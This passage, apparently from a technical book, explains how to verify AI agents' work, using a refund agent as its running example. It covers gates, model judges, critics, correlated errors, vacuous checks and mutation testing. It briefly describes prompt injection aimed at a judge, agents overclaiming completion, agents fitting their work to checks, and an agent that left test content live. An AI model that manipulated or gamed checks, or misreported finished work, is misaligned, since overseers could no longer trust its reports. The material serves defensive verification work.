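The ledger keeps old verdicts after a repair, so a reader needs to use the latest verdict for each step. For example, step 4 might pass, return to pending because of a repair, and then fail, but the ledger would still contain the earlier pass.

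### Adding a model as a second judge

No simple program can decide whether the email in step 6 explains the refund clearly, so a shop may want a language model to judge it. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a rule for adding a judge safely. Let α be the false accept rate, the share of wrong results that a gate passes, and let β be the false reject rate, the share of right results that it fails. If a result must pass both a deterministic gate G_det and a judge, the combined gate G satisfies

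α(G) ≤ α(G_det) and β(G) ≥ β(G_det).

A result must pass both the deterministic gate and the judge, so adding the judge can't create new false accepts, however unreliable it is. Right results that fail the deterministic gate still fail, and the judge may reject others. If passing either one were enough, adding the judge could create new false accepts but not new false rejects, and a result that failed the deterministic gate could still be accepted. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software therefore allows only the version in which both must pass.

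The rule also limits the damage from prompt injection, which is text written to manipulate a model. A customer might write a message that persuades the judge to approve a refund, but the payment would still have to pass the deterministic check. However, the protection is only as strong as the deterministic check for each step. For the email, that check confirms only that a message went out, so a manipulated judge could still let a misleading explanation through.

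The inequalities also apply only when the verdicts being compared are on the same set of results. In a loop, the agent tries again after a rejection, so if the judge rejects a correct email, the next version may be wrong and pass both checks. The share of finished runs with a wrong result could therefore rise, even though the false accept rate for a given set of results can't. Sending the judge's rejections to a person instead of back to the agent would avoid this.

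### When a verdict expires

A verdict describes the state of the work when the gate read it. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe how agents at MewDesign, a commercial design product, avoid relying on old verdicts. The agents plan, write and review code through GitHub, a site where developers store code and discuss changes. Each piece of evidence is a record of the form

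(claim, artifact, version, verifier, result, timestamp).

The version identifies the exact commit the verifier checked. A task can close only if every required claim has a record with a passing result for the current version. If anyone adds a commit, earlier records no longer count, even if the change looks trivial. The same rule applies to human approvals. Each approval covers one action on one version, and an agent can use it only once.

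Pang and colleagues examined 50 records from 26 work items. Five proposed changes reached the point where a person could approve an exact version for a test release. Three went ahead, and two stopped before merging. In one case, a new commit arrived after approval, and the workflow blocked reuse of the old approval and test results. This shows the rule can work in practice, but five cases from the team's own product can't show how reliable it is.

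Software enforces some of the rules more strictly than others. A program compares versions, but someone could still add a commit between the comparison and the next action. Some limits on what an agent may do exist only in its written instructions. Humans control releases to the live product.

The refund procedure needs a similar rule. After the agent decides in step 3 that the shop owes a refund, the customer might write that the crack was already there when they bought the kettle at a discount. The decision was correct given the earlier messages, but the shop should check it again before paying. The shop could store the ID of the customer's latest message with the verdict and treat the verdict as expired when a new message arrives.

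A shop needs a narrower rule than the one for code. Each verdict should expire only when something its check relied on changes. If every change to the order record cancelled the earlier verdicts, the update in step 5 would cancel the decision in step 3.

### What workflow engines leave to convention

Companies already use software to manage long procedures. Bhardwaj and colleagues discuss Temporal, a durable workflow engine, meaning one that can resume a procedure after the program running it crashes. Temporal can retry a failed step, limit the time and number of retries, pause for a person, and keep a complete history of events. A shop that uses such an engine doesn't need to build these features for its refund agent.

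The engine runs whatever completion condition the developer has written, which may be a careful query to the payment service or may simply accept the agent's statement that it has finished. The history records what the engine did and what each step returned, but it contains an independent judgement of the work only if the developer added one. Microsoft's Agent Framework comes closer to independent checking because it can rerun an agent, up to a limit, until an evaluator accepts the work. However, the evaluator runs in the same software environment as the agent, and nothing guarantees that the agent can't affect it.

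How much this matters depends on what the agent can edit. A refund agent usually can't edit the shop's workflow code, so an ordinary validation step may be independent enough if it reads the payment service directly. A coding agent may be able to edit the repository that contains its own tests, so the protected files in a bounded loop matter more there.

### Other systems with gates

Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe a system in which agents can only propose that a task is complete. A verifier that can read but not change the work then accepts the proposal, or blocks it if the evidence is missing or unclear. In the published records, 1,791 of 1,800 verifications with a known outcome ended in success. Nguyen and Tran warn that this isn't a success rate for tasks. Nearly all the records came from one source,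 and only 17 came from real use. The figure would also be high if the verifier rarely rejected bad work.

Nguyen and Tran also tested a second checker without letting it block anything. It would have blocked 518 cases, only 2 of them correctly. Under the rule for combining gates, requiring its approval couldn't have increased false accepts, but it would have stopped hundreds of good results. They kept the checker advisory.

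*ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) ranks the claims in an agent's memory by their evidence. A claim starts as unverified and becomes "self-supported" when any evidence is attached, even another stored fact. A tool's output makes it "tool-supported", and a person's approval makes it "supervisor-verified". The lower levels help in deciding which memories to trust more, but they are too weak to justify recording a step as done. If a gate accepted self-supported claims, an agent could store the sentence "the customer has been refunded" and use it to support the claim that step 4 is done. A gate should require at least a tool's output and check that it concerns the right refund.

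*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps two records of a procedure's status. The agent writes one, listing what it claims to have done. A separate program, the orchestrator, keeps the official one, which the agent can't edit. A validator checks the files the agent produced, and the orchestrator moves to the next stage only if they pass. If anything is missing, the agent gets a list of what to add and tries again, up to a fixed limit. Each stage runs with only its own instructions and tools, so the agent can't skip ahead.

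Before using the gates, StateGate tests each one on deliberately damaged sample files to catch any that pass everything. But when a stopped run resumes, StateGate doesn't repeat checks that already passed, so it may rely on an outdated result.

Huang and colleagues compared StateGate with three other designs on one security task, finding a hidden flaw in a program. One of the other designs had gates between stages but relied on the agent's report within each stage. Its agent converted 25,232 files into readable code but analysed only 19 and missed the flaw. StateGate's agent converted 178 files, analysed them all and found the flaw. One task isn't enough to establish how much of this difference came from the gates.

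They also argue mathematically that gates keep working however long the agent's instructions become. If each of m gates has a probability δ of failing, the chance that a run meets all its requirements is (1 − δ)^m. This chance doesn't depend on the length of the instructions, but it equals 1 only if the gates never fail. With 20 gates and a 1% failure rate for each, the chance is about 82%.

StateGate can also count items or inspect the log of tool calls. A gate could record step 2 of the refund procedure as done only once the log shows that the agent opened all three earlier tickets. In the run described above, this would have stopped the agent before it made a decision, but the check still wouldn't show whether the agent would have recognised signs of abuse in the tickets.

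## Steps that no simple check can decide

Four rows in the earlier table of checks had only a partial check or none, including step 2 of the refund procedure, reading the previous tickets. A shop's options for such a step depend on what the check is missing.

| Kind of step | Example | What a check lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Explain a refusal fairly | A criterion that a program can apply |
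| Reading and search | Look for abuse in earlier tickets | Evidence that the agent understood the text, or that there was nothing to find |
| Late effect | Pay a refund that the customer's bank may return next week | Evidence, until the effect appears |
| Effect out of reach | Get the explanation to the customer | Access to the customer's inbox |
| Step that can only be redone | Decide from a photograph whether a kettle is cracked | A different route to the answer |

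### Reading and searching

An access log is good evidence that the agent did not open a ticket. It is weaker evidence that the agent read one, because it shows only that the text reached the model. In the overclaiming study by Smyth and colleagues, agents that had opened every file still missed about a third of the planted defects.

A report that there was nothing to find is harder to check. An agent might search the tickets for the word "fraud", get no results and report no sign of abuse. The log would record the search term, so a reviewer could see that the search was too narrow, but not what a better search would have found.

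The shop can test for this by planting tickets. It copies a customer's account, adds a ticket that any careful reader should report, such as a complaint about a third cracked kettle, and runs step 2 on the copy. If the agent reports 18 of 20 such tickets, it missed 10%. With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 1% to 32%.

The result applies only to abuse that resembles the planted tickets. It also measures how well the agent usually reads tickets, so it can't show whether the agent judged today's customer correctly. Planting a ticket in the live run would show whether the agent noticed that ticket today, but the harness would have to remove it before step 3, or an innocent customer might lose a refund.

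### Comparing two related runs

When nobody knows the right decision on a claim, the shop can use a metamorphic relation, like the one that tested an exponential function earlier. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a relation as an implication from a relation between inputs to one between outputs:

R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

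where f is the system under test. For refund eligibility, let x₁ be the claim for the kettle, which the customer made 12 days after buying it. Let x₂ be the same claim made after 5 days. The policy sets only a latest date, so claiming sooner can't make the customer less eligible:

x₂ is x₁ made sooner ⇒ not (f(x₁) = allow and f(x₂) = refuse).

The harness runs step 3 on both versions without paying anything. If the agent allows the claim on day 12 and refuses it on day 5, at least one decision is wrong, but the relation doesn't show which. An agent that allows every claim would satisfy this relation, so the shop should also test a change that must reverse the decision, such as moving the claim to day 45.

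Cho and colleagues tried 36 relations on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests of tasks such as answering questions and classifying sentiment. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. The researchers examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults and 38% to be false alarms.

The relations also flagged only about a quarter of the wrong answers. In about 10% of tests, the answer to the original input was wrong and the relation failed, but in about 27% the answer was wrong and the relation still held. A model that misinterprets the original input will often misinterpret the second in the same way.

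Most false alarms came from changes to the input that altered its meaning too much or too little. One test was supposed to add a harmless misspelling but turned "capital" into "apitpul". The refund relation should produce fewer false alarms because a program can change the date exactly and compare two fixed answers. The program must also change any mention of that date in the customer's message, such as "I bought it twelve days ago".

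Chance variation between runs can also cause a violation. When Cho and colleagues reran each failed test for a total of ten runs, 28% failed every time and 62% failed at least six times. A shop should therefore repeat a failed comparison before acting on it.

Bhardwaj proposes relations for multi-step agents. One is that changing the order of the documents an agent reads shouldn't change the facts in its answer. In step 2, the harness could shuffle the three tickets and check that the agent reaches the same conclusion about abuse. This would expose an agent that reads only the first ticket carefully, but not one that overlooks the same sign of abuse in every order.

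### Effects that appear later or elsewhere

The payment service may list a refund as completed, but the customer's bank may return it days later because the card account is closed. The harness can schedule a second read of the payment record and leave that part of the step unverified until then. The email to the customer can't wait a week, so it should say that the shop has sent the money, which is true even if the bank returns it.

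Other late effects have no date by which the outcome is known. If the customer writes again to ask why they got 60 euros, the explanation probably wasn't clear. If they don't, they may have understood it or given up.

When a step's effect is in a system the harness can't query, the shop can ask someone who can see the effect. For example, the mail server's log records nothing after the customer's email provider accepts a message, but a reply from the customer shows that the message arrived, provided the agent couldn't have written the reply itself.

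A second party like this can confirm only what it can see. The customer can confirm that the money arrived but not that the policy allowed the refund. Many customers won't reply, and one who wants a second payment has a reason to deny receiving the first. A bank or courier usually has less to gain from a false answer.

### Auditing a sample

People can check steps that a program can't, but rarely all of them. If a share p of the steps recorded as done are false and a person checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false step is

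1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of the steps are false, the chance that 59 checks find at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. If the checks find nothing, the shop can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the steps are false. It can't conclude that none are, because at a rate of 2% the same audit would find nothing about 30% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes 299 checks.

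The calculation assumes that the person recognises every false step they see. If they recognise only 80%, the number of checks rises from 59 to 74. For step 2, the person would have to read the tickets, because someone who reads only the agent's summary will miss whatever it leaves out.

The sample must also be random. An employee who picks the refunds that look suspicious will probably find more mistakes per hour, but can't use that sample to estimate how many mistakes remain. An audit measures the procedure as a whole, so the shop can't use it to determine whether a particular customer's unchecked refund was correct.

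### Critics that run the work

Another remedy is to have a critic, a separate model instance, examine the agent's work. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 designs for making a harness check work, including critics. They tested seven coding models: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5.

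The designs fall into four layers, depending on when the harness intervenes and who does the checking. The table shows how each layer changed the share of tasks solved, averaged over the models, on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified (a set of real issues from software projects). The ranges cover the designs within a layer, and costs are multiples of the cost of the same harness without the added checking.

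| Layer | Designs | Terminal-Bench, points | SWE-bench Verified, points | Cost on Terminal-Bench | Cost on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start to test the work | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the run | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| A request to recheck or continue when the agent tries to finish | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 for rejections | 1.48–1.56 for rejections |
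| Review by a separate critic | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

Zhang and colleagues call the third layer "completion gates", but the agent still checks its own work there. In the designs that reject the work, the harness sends the agent a message that an automated check found the task incomplete, although no such check ran. The agent then usually keeps working for a dozen or more steps, which explains the cost.

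The critic is Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheap model. It starts in a fresh context with the task and access to the agent's working environment. Its instructions are to list the requirements, run the finished work as a user would, and calculate expected answers without reusing the agent's method. It may not change the work. If it finds a fault, the agent gets the findings and can revise, but the harness accepts the revision without another review, so the critic can't block it.

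In all four designs, the critic sees the agent's changes and works from the task's requirements. In some, it also sees the agent's trajectory, and in some it also tries to disprove the agent's claims. The last column lists every model that gained nothing or got worse.

| What the critic sees | What it checks | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | No gain or a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Requirements and claims | +5.9 | +5.1 | Terminal-Bench: both DeepSeek models 0. SWE-bench: Qwen3.7-Max −1.1, DeepSeek V4-Flash −3.4 |
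| Changes | Requirements | +6.9 | +6.6 | Terminal-Bench: GLM-5.2 0, Kimi −1.2. SWE-bench: Qwen3.7-Max 0, GLM-5.2 0 |
| Changes and trajectory | Requirements and claims | +8.4 | +6.1 | SWE-bench: DeepSeek V4-Pro 0 |
| Changes and trajectory | Requirements | +9.5 | +3.9 | SWE-bench: GLM-5.2 −3.4, DeepSeek V4-Flash −2.3 |

Critics helped in 45 of the 56 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The average gains on SWE-bench depend heavily on Kimi, which gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points. Without Kimi, they would range from about 1.9 to 4.8 points. The results for single models are also uncertain. For most Terminal-Bench results, the published percentages imply only about 84 runs per model, so one extra success moves a score by 1.2 points.

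The logs include cases where a critic helped by finding an error. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern to find dates in log lines containing an IP address, tested it, and declared the task finished. The critic then tried a line with the date before the address. The pattern found nothing, and the agent corrected it. In another task, Qwen3.7-Max translated a program from COBOL, an older programming language, to Python. The critic made a balance negative and found that the new program wrote a minus sign that the original left out.

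A correct finding doesn't guarantee a repair. In one task, the critic confirmed that a program didn't finish cleaning up after a user cancelled it, but GLM-5.2 reached its 45-minute limit before fixing the fault. An agent can also damage finished work by checking it. When asked to recheck its work, Kimi tested a web deployment by publishing test content, left the content in place and failed a task that it had passed when it wasn't asked to recheck.

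More reviewing produced smaller gains. Average accuracy on Terminal-Bench rose to 62.7% with one critic, 65.8% with four critics working separately, and 66.1% with four rounds of review. A second round of review lowered Kimi's accuracy from 60.7% to 58.3%.

The study also covers work that calls for judgement. In blind comparisons, employees of the researchers' company judged games, posters and other visual products made with and without each kind of checking. Versions made with a critic won more comparisons than they lost, by 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points across the four critic designs. Versions made with initial instructions or with reminders each lost more than they won, by 3.2 points. So a critic can improve work that has no automatic test, although people had to judge the improvement here.

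### How critics differ from transcript judges

These results look much better than those of Advani's judges. The critics had an important advantage because they could try inputs the agent never considered, while a judge that reads a transcript has only the evidence the agent chose to produce.

But the two studies measured different things. Advani measured how well a judge's verdicts separated false successes from true ones in customer service. Zhang and colleagues measured how many coding tasks agents solved after a critic's feedback, which doesn't show how often the critic was right. Even an invented rejection raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench by up to 6 points, so part of a critic's benefit may come just from making the agent continue. A direct comparison would have one model judge the same finished runs with and without access to the environment, and score its verdicts against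 the official tests.

For the refund agent, a critic with read access to the shop's systems could open the tickets and look for abuse itself, but it couldn't make a second payment to see what happens.

### Whether a second model makes the same mistake

A critic that rereads the tickets is redoing the step, and it may overlook whatever the agent overlooked. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Verification Mirage* with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. When checking in a fresh context, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. When they solved the question again without seeing the first answer, they repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it in 79.0% of cases.

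All six models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers than the other models' wrong answers. After Jin and colleagues adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. This is a reason to use a different model as the critic, but different models still share many errors.

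*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. On a leaderboard of 349 models, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

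Shared errors limit how accurate a vote can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

Models may agree because they learned from similar text or because one wrong option is unusually tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that agreement between two models has to be compared with how often models in general choose each wrong option. Models also make correlated errors outside multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on models that made rough numerical estimates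 in four sets of questions. The errors of two different models correlated at 0.37 to 0.60, compared with 0.73 to 0.91 for two answers from the same model. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause.

For a critic, it matters more whether it misses the same defects. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed them in fresh sessions. Two sessions of the same model both found 52.2% of the errors that at least one of them found. When the two sessions used different models, the overlap was 37 to 46%.

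One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two models. A lightweight Gemini model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song worked alone, and the records of the Claude reviews are weaker evidence because they don't include the model's original output.

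Reviewers also find a stronger agent's errors harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern in advanced mathematics. In that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both found errors least often in Gemini's answers, so the results don't show that a model is always worst at reviewing itself.

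The same model can still be a useful critic if it works with different information. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives four reasons: several attempts at a task can reveal disagreements, the critic can focus on one claim, it can look up evidence that the attempts left out, and it can follow checks that people wrote after earlier failures.

In the blog post *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, Meiklejohn (2026) argues that a check is stronger when it uses a different representation of the work. In his example, the coding tool Cursor has an agent that writes the code for a web page and then examines a screenshot of the page. The screenshot can reveal faults that are hard to see in the code. But Meiklejohn goes too far when he claims that this prevents the agent from making the same mistake twice, because an agent that misunderstood the request may accept the wrong page.

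Jin and colleagues' remedy was to replace the general question "is this answer right?" with a narrow one. Suppose the agent says a photograph shows a cracked kettle, but a second attempt identifies the line as a reflection. A new session, without seeing either answer, is given only the photograph and a question such as "does the line interrupt the edge of the rim?", and its response decides between the two. In their medical tests, this kind of check caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. This is an improvement, but the check is still too weak to justify recording a step as done.

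### Redesigning the step

The shop can change the step instead of looking for a better check, for example by separating the facts in it from the judgement. The explanation in step 6 must include the right amount, the reason for the decision and the date the money should arrive. If the agent submits these as separate fields, a program can compare them with the records and insert them into the email. That leaves only the tone and clarity of the remaining text to judge.

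Another way is to require an artifact, something the agent must produce that it could hardly produce without doing the work. For step 2, this could be a table with a row for every earlier ticket:

- the ticket's ID
- a quotation of the customer's main complaint
- the product concerned
- whether the ticket shows a sign of abuse, and why

A program can check that every ticket in the database has a row and that each quotation appears in the right ticket. The agent in the earlier run had seen only the titles, so it couldn't have supplied the quotations. An agent could still copy a sentence from each ticket without considering what it means. But the table leaves only a few short judgements to check, and an employee or a critic can compare each one with its supporting text.

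The shop can also leave a decision to someone who knows the answer. If the customer selects the order on a form, the agent no longer has to guess which of two kettles broke, and the check on step 1 becomes much stronger.

Each change has a drawback. Customers have to fill in forms, agents use more tokens, and a fixed table may leave no place for something unusual that a careful reader would have mentioned. The table should therefore have a field for other observations, even though no program can check them.

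### Recording a step as unverified

Some part of a step may still have no decisive check. The harness can record that part as done or as unverified, the status already suggested for a step with a broken check. If it records "done", the refund, which the shop has confirmed, would have the same status as the claim that the tickets show no abuse, which the shop has only from the agent. An employee who later investigates the account would then have no reason to read the tickets again.

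The label "unverified" distinguishes the two. It is most useful with a reason, such as "the agent opened all three tickets, but nobody has checked its conclusion". The critics in Zhang and colleagues' study similarly had to report a requirement as unverified if they couldn't run the decisive test, and say what had stopped them. Before accepting anything, they also had to consider whether they had repeated the agent's error.

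The objection is that people learn to ignore the label. If a shop handles 300 refunds a day and each has two unverified steps, its employees see 600 labels a day. Nearly all of those steps will be fine, so employees may stop reading the labels and miss the few that matter. The shop would then have the work of labeling steps without the benefit, and perhaps a false sense of security.

This is a good argument against showing every label to a person, but not against recording them. The harness can use each label to decide what happens next. If step 2 is unverified, for example, it could let a refund below 100 euros go ahead and include it in the random audit, but hold any larger refund until an employee has read the tickets. Bhardwaj's framework applies the same idea before an agent goes into service. When test results are inconclusive, a person decides whether to approve or block the new version.

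The shop can also measure whether its employees ignore the "unverified" label. It can add a few test cases in which the agent has missed obvious abuse, mark step 2 as unverified, and count how many the employees catch before any money leaves the account.

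## How checks go wrong and how to measure it

Checks make mistakes, so even a checked step can be recorded as done when it isn't. As in the rule for combining gates, α is a check's false accept rate and β is its false reject rate. The shop also needs to know how many of its accepted results are wrong, which depends on how often the agent gets the step wrong.

### How many accepted results are wrong

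Let e be the chance that an attempt is wrong. An attempt can pass in two ways:

- It is wrong and the check misses the error, with probability eα.
- It is right and the check doesn't reject it, with probability (1 − e)(1 − β).

The check rejects everything else, with probability r = 1 − eα − (1 − e)(1 − β). Suppose the agent tries again after each rejection, and every new attempt has the same chances as the first. The process ends with a wrong result on attempt k with probability r^(k−1) × eα. Adding this up over all k gives the share of accepted results that are wrong:

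eα / (eα + (1 − e)(1 − β)).

The table assumes a check that passes 10% of wrong results and never rejects a right one. The last column shows how low α would have to be to keep the share of wrong results at 5%.

| Chance that an attempt is wrong (e) | Accepted results that are wrong | Average attempts | α needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.1% | 1.4 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 1.8 | 5.3% |
| 0.7 | 18.9% | 2.7 | 2.3% |
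| 0.9 | 47.4% | 5.3 | 0.6% |

In the last row, 90 of every 100 attempts are wrong. The check passes 9 of those and all 10 correct ones, so 9 of the 19 accepted results are wrong. A "done" from the same check is therefore least reliable on the steps the agent most often gets wrong.

Limiting the number of attempts doesn't change this share, but it changes how many results the harness accepts. With e = 0.9 and a single attempt, the harness accepts a wrong result 9% of the time and a right one 10% of the time, and records the rest as failed. With three attempts, these figures rise to 22% and 25%. In both cases, nearly half of the accepted results are wrong.

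Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that reliability figures for agents rarely take the number of attempts into account. They give the chance that a wrong result passes at least once in m attempts as

1 − (1 − α)^m.

With α = 0.1, this is 10% for one attempt and 65% for ten. The formula assumes that the agent never gets the step right and that each wrong attempt has a new chance of passing the check. The second assumption fails when a deterministic gate rereads the same file, because it returns the same result each time.

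### When the agent learns from rejections

Most harnesses give the agent the reason its work failed, so later attempts aren't independent of earlier ones. If the message identifies the real fault, e, the chance that an attempt is wrong, falls. For example, if the message shows that the order record still has no refund, the agent can send the update again and will probably succeed. If e falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and α, the chance that the check accepts a wrong result, stays at 0.1, the share of wrong results among those accepted falls from 47% to 9%.

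The agent may instead change only what the check looks at. Its work is then still wrong but more likely to pass, so α rises. If e stays at 0.9 and α rises to 0.3, the share of passing results that are wrong increases to 73%.

Feedback may also have no effect. An agent that misread the refund policy may repeat the same mistake on every attempt, so a deterministic gate will either pass the first attempt or reject them all.

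Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring α separately for first, second and later attempts, but they don't yet have enough data. Their ledger stores the verdict on each attempt but not whether it was right, so a person would also have to judge a sample of the accepted results. A team could get an earlier warning by splitting its checks into two sets. The agent would get feedback only from the first set, and the harness would run the second set at the end. If later attempts increasingly passed the first set but failed the second, the agent would probably be fitting its work to the feedback.

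### Checks that pass when nothing is there

Some false accepts come from flaws in the check's logic. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a gate vacuous if it passes when the thing it should check is missing or empty. The term comes from formal verification, where a rule can hold only because the situation it describes never occurs.

One gate checked a set of accounts by requiring debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. Accounts with no transactions meet both conditions, because zero equals zero and no transaction lacks a category. The agent's instructions said not to delete transactions, but the gate didn't check this.

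Another gate was meant to catch invented court cases in legal documents. It built a search pattern from the abbreviations in a list of known law reports (the published series in which court decisions appear), then checked each citation that matched the pattern against the same list. When Bhardwaj and colleagues gave it the invented case *Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100*, the gate passed the document. The list didn't include the F.3d series, so the pattern didn't match the citation and the gate found nothing to check. An invented citation is more likely than a real one to name an unlisted series, so the gate was more likely to skip invented citations than real ones.

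A statement about every item in a collection is true when the collection is empty, so a test of that statement can be vacuous, passing without checking anything. Reviewers easily miss this fault because each condition is correct when read on its own. Bhardwaj and colleagues searched the 2,811 test functions for their own software and found 14 vacuous tests. Three were security tests about the software's tools that still passed when the software had no tools. Whoever wrote another of the 14 had spent that same day fixing vacuous gates.

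The fix is to require that an item exist before checking its properties. The accounts gate now stores the IDs of the original transactions and fails if any are missing, which also catches partial deletion. The citation gate needs a way to find citations without relying on its list, such as searching for the general form of a citation. The harness could then record a citation to an unlisted series as unverified.

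The table of earlier tickets proposed for step 2 of the refund procedure needs a check for missing rows. A gate that checks only whether each row contains a genuine quotation would pass an empty table. Requiring at least one row would wrongly reject the empty table of a new customer, who has no earlier tickets. The gate should get the list of the customer's earlier tickets from the database and require one row for each.

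### Checks whose subject supplies the answer

Requiring evidence doesn't help when the party being checked chooses the evidence. The package installer described earlier, whose test used an overly permissive stand-in, shows this weakness of self-attestation. The invoice check has the same weakness because its expected amount came from the agent's own call.

Two other cases come from the software around Bhardwaj and colleagues' gates. Their harness requires every passing verdict to include a reason, but the code that tested for an empty reason relied on a function that the reason object could define, so an empty reason could pass. In the second case, the ledger recorded which gate had made a decision, but it took the gate's name from the gate itself. Linking the entries by hashes would reveal later changes to the record, but not that the gate had supplied a false name.

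The harness can again fix this by supplying the value itself. It can measure the length of the reason with its own function and record the name of the gate it selected.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found these faults by having two commercial coding agents review the software, then reproducing each finding by hand. The agents hadn't written the code, so their findings are more independent than the team's own tests. But nobody knows how many faults the agents missed, so the review doesn't show how common self-attestation is.

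### Testing a gate on known errors

Measuring α requires running the gate on results known to be wrong. If the gate's author writes these results, they will mostly contain mistakes the author had already considered. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to avoid this by adapting mutation testing, a method from the 1970s in which testers insert faults into a program and count how many its tests detect.

The researchers started with results that an agent had produced and the gate had accepted. A program then created two kinds of variant. One kind ruined the result by emptying a file, filling it with blank space or replacing its contents with filler text. The other changed the file without making the result wrong. The type of edit determined whether a variant counted as right or wrong before any gate ran, so they couldn't drop a variant because a gate had missed it.

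The program that made the variants also had to work without sight of the gates. An automatic test reads the program's code and rejects it if it does any of the following:

- imports a gate
- opens a gate's source code
- treats a particular task differently because of its name
- starts another program

This rules out direct use of information about a gate. The variants still aren't fully independent, because the same team wrote the gates and the edits, and every starting file had already passed its gate.

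Simple edits can't produce some kinds of errors, such as a test file that looks complete but tests the wrong part of a program. Five agent programs therefore wrote a second set of variants. Each agent saw a task's instructions, its description and the finished result, but not the gate, and wrote versions that met the wording of the task but defeated its purpose. The 38 variants revealed 16 defects.

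### What the measurement found

Bhardwaj and colleagues' catalogue contains 69 loops, each with a task, a gate and a limit on attempts. The simple edits covered 57 of them. The paper explains only 11 of the 12 exclusions: four loops needed software that the package didn't include, three needed an external scanner, three depended on the relation between files, and one required something to be absent.

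The researchers report 47 defects:

| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| The gate accepted a wrong result | 20 |
| The gate still accepted a wrong result after a partial repair | 14 |
| The gate reported that it couldn't judge a result it should have rejected | 11 |
| The gate rejected a right result | 2 |

The paper sometimes describes these 47 defects as 47 defective gates. The number of gates may be lower, because the count could include a gate twice if its repair failed. The paper attributes all 47 defects to vacuity, but vacuity can't explain the two cases where a gate rejected correct results.

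The measurement had faults of its own. An early version recognised only one type of gate, so it covered 34 loops and silently left out the rest. After the team fixed this, the gates still reported that they couldn't judge 84 of the 233 simple variants. The false accept rate looked perfect partly because the calculation left out these difficult cases.

### Why a score of zero was misleading

After repairing the gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues reran both sets of variants. They then tried a new type of edit without changing the gates again. These edits kept a file's structure but removed its content, leaving headings with no text below them or records with blank fields.

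| Measure | Variants used for repairs | Fresh variants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong variants | 209 | 60 |
| Accepted by a gate | 0 | 14 (23.3%) |
| 95% interval for the false accept rate | 0 to 1.8% | 14.4 to 35.4% |
| Right variants | 62 | 35 |
| Rejected by a gate | 0 | 0 |

The first column shows that the repairs worked on the variants that had revealed the defects. It can't show that the gates had no other defects, because the team had kept repairing the gates until these variants revealed no more. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this result saturation, meaning that the test set was exhausted.

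The interval of 0 to 1.8% accounts for chance in a sample of 209, but not for kinds of error that the sample leaves out. The three simple destructive edits each removed the entire content of a file, so they mainly tested whether a gate could detect that all the content was missing.

At first, the gates appeared to wrongly accept 21 of 67 fresh variants. The researchers examined all 21 and removed seven that weren't wrong. For example, one task required tests to contain no fixed delays, and emptying the tests met that requirement, so the gate was right to pass them. This correction was reasonable, but the researchers were judging their own gates, and an outside reviewer might have disagreed about some cases.

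Three of the remaining 14 errors came from an incomplete repair. The team had earlier found a gate that checked a document's headings but not whether there was text below them. They repaired that gate but missed three others with the same fault, one of which accepted a data processing agreement with headings but no clauses. The simple edits couldn't expose this fault because they removed the headings too.

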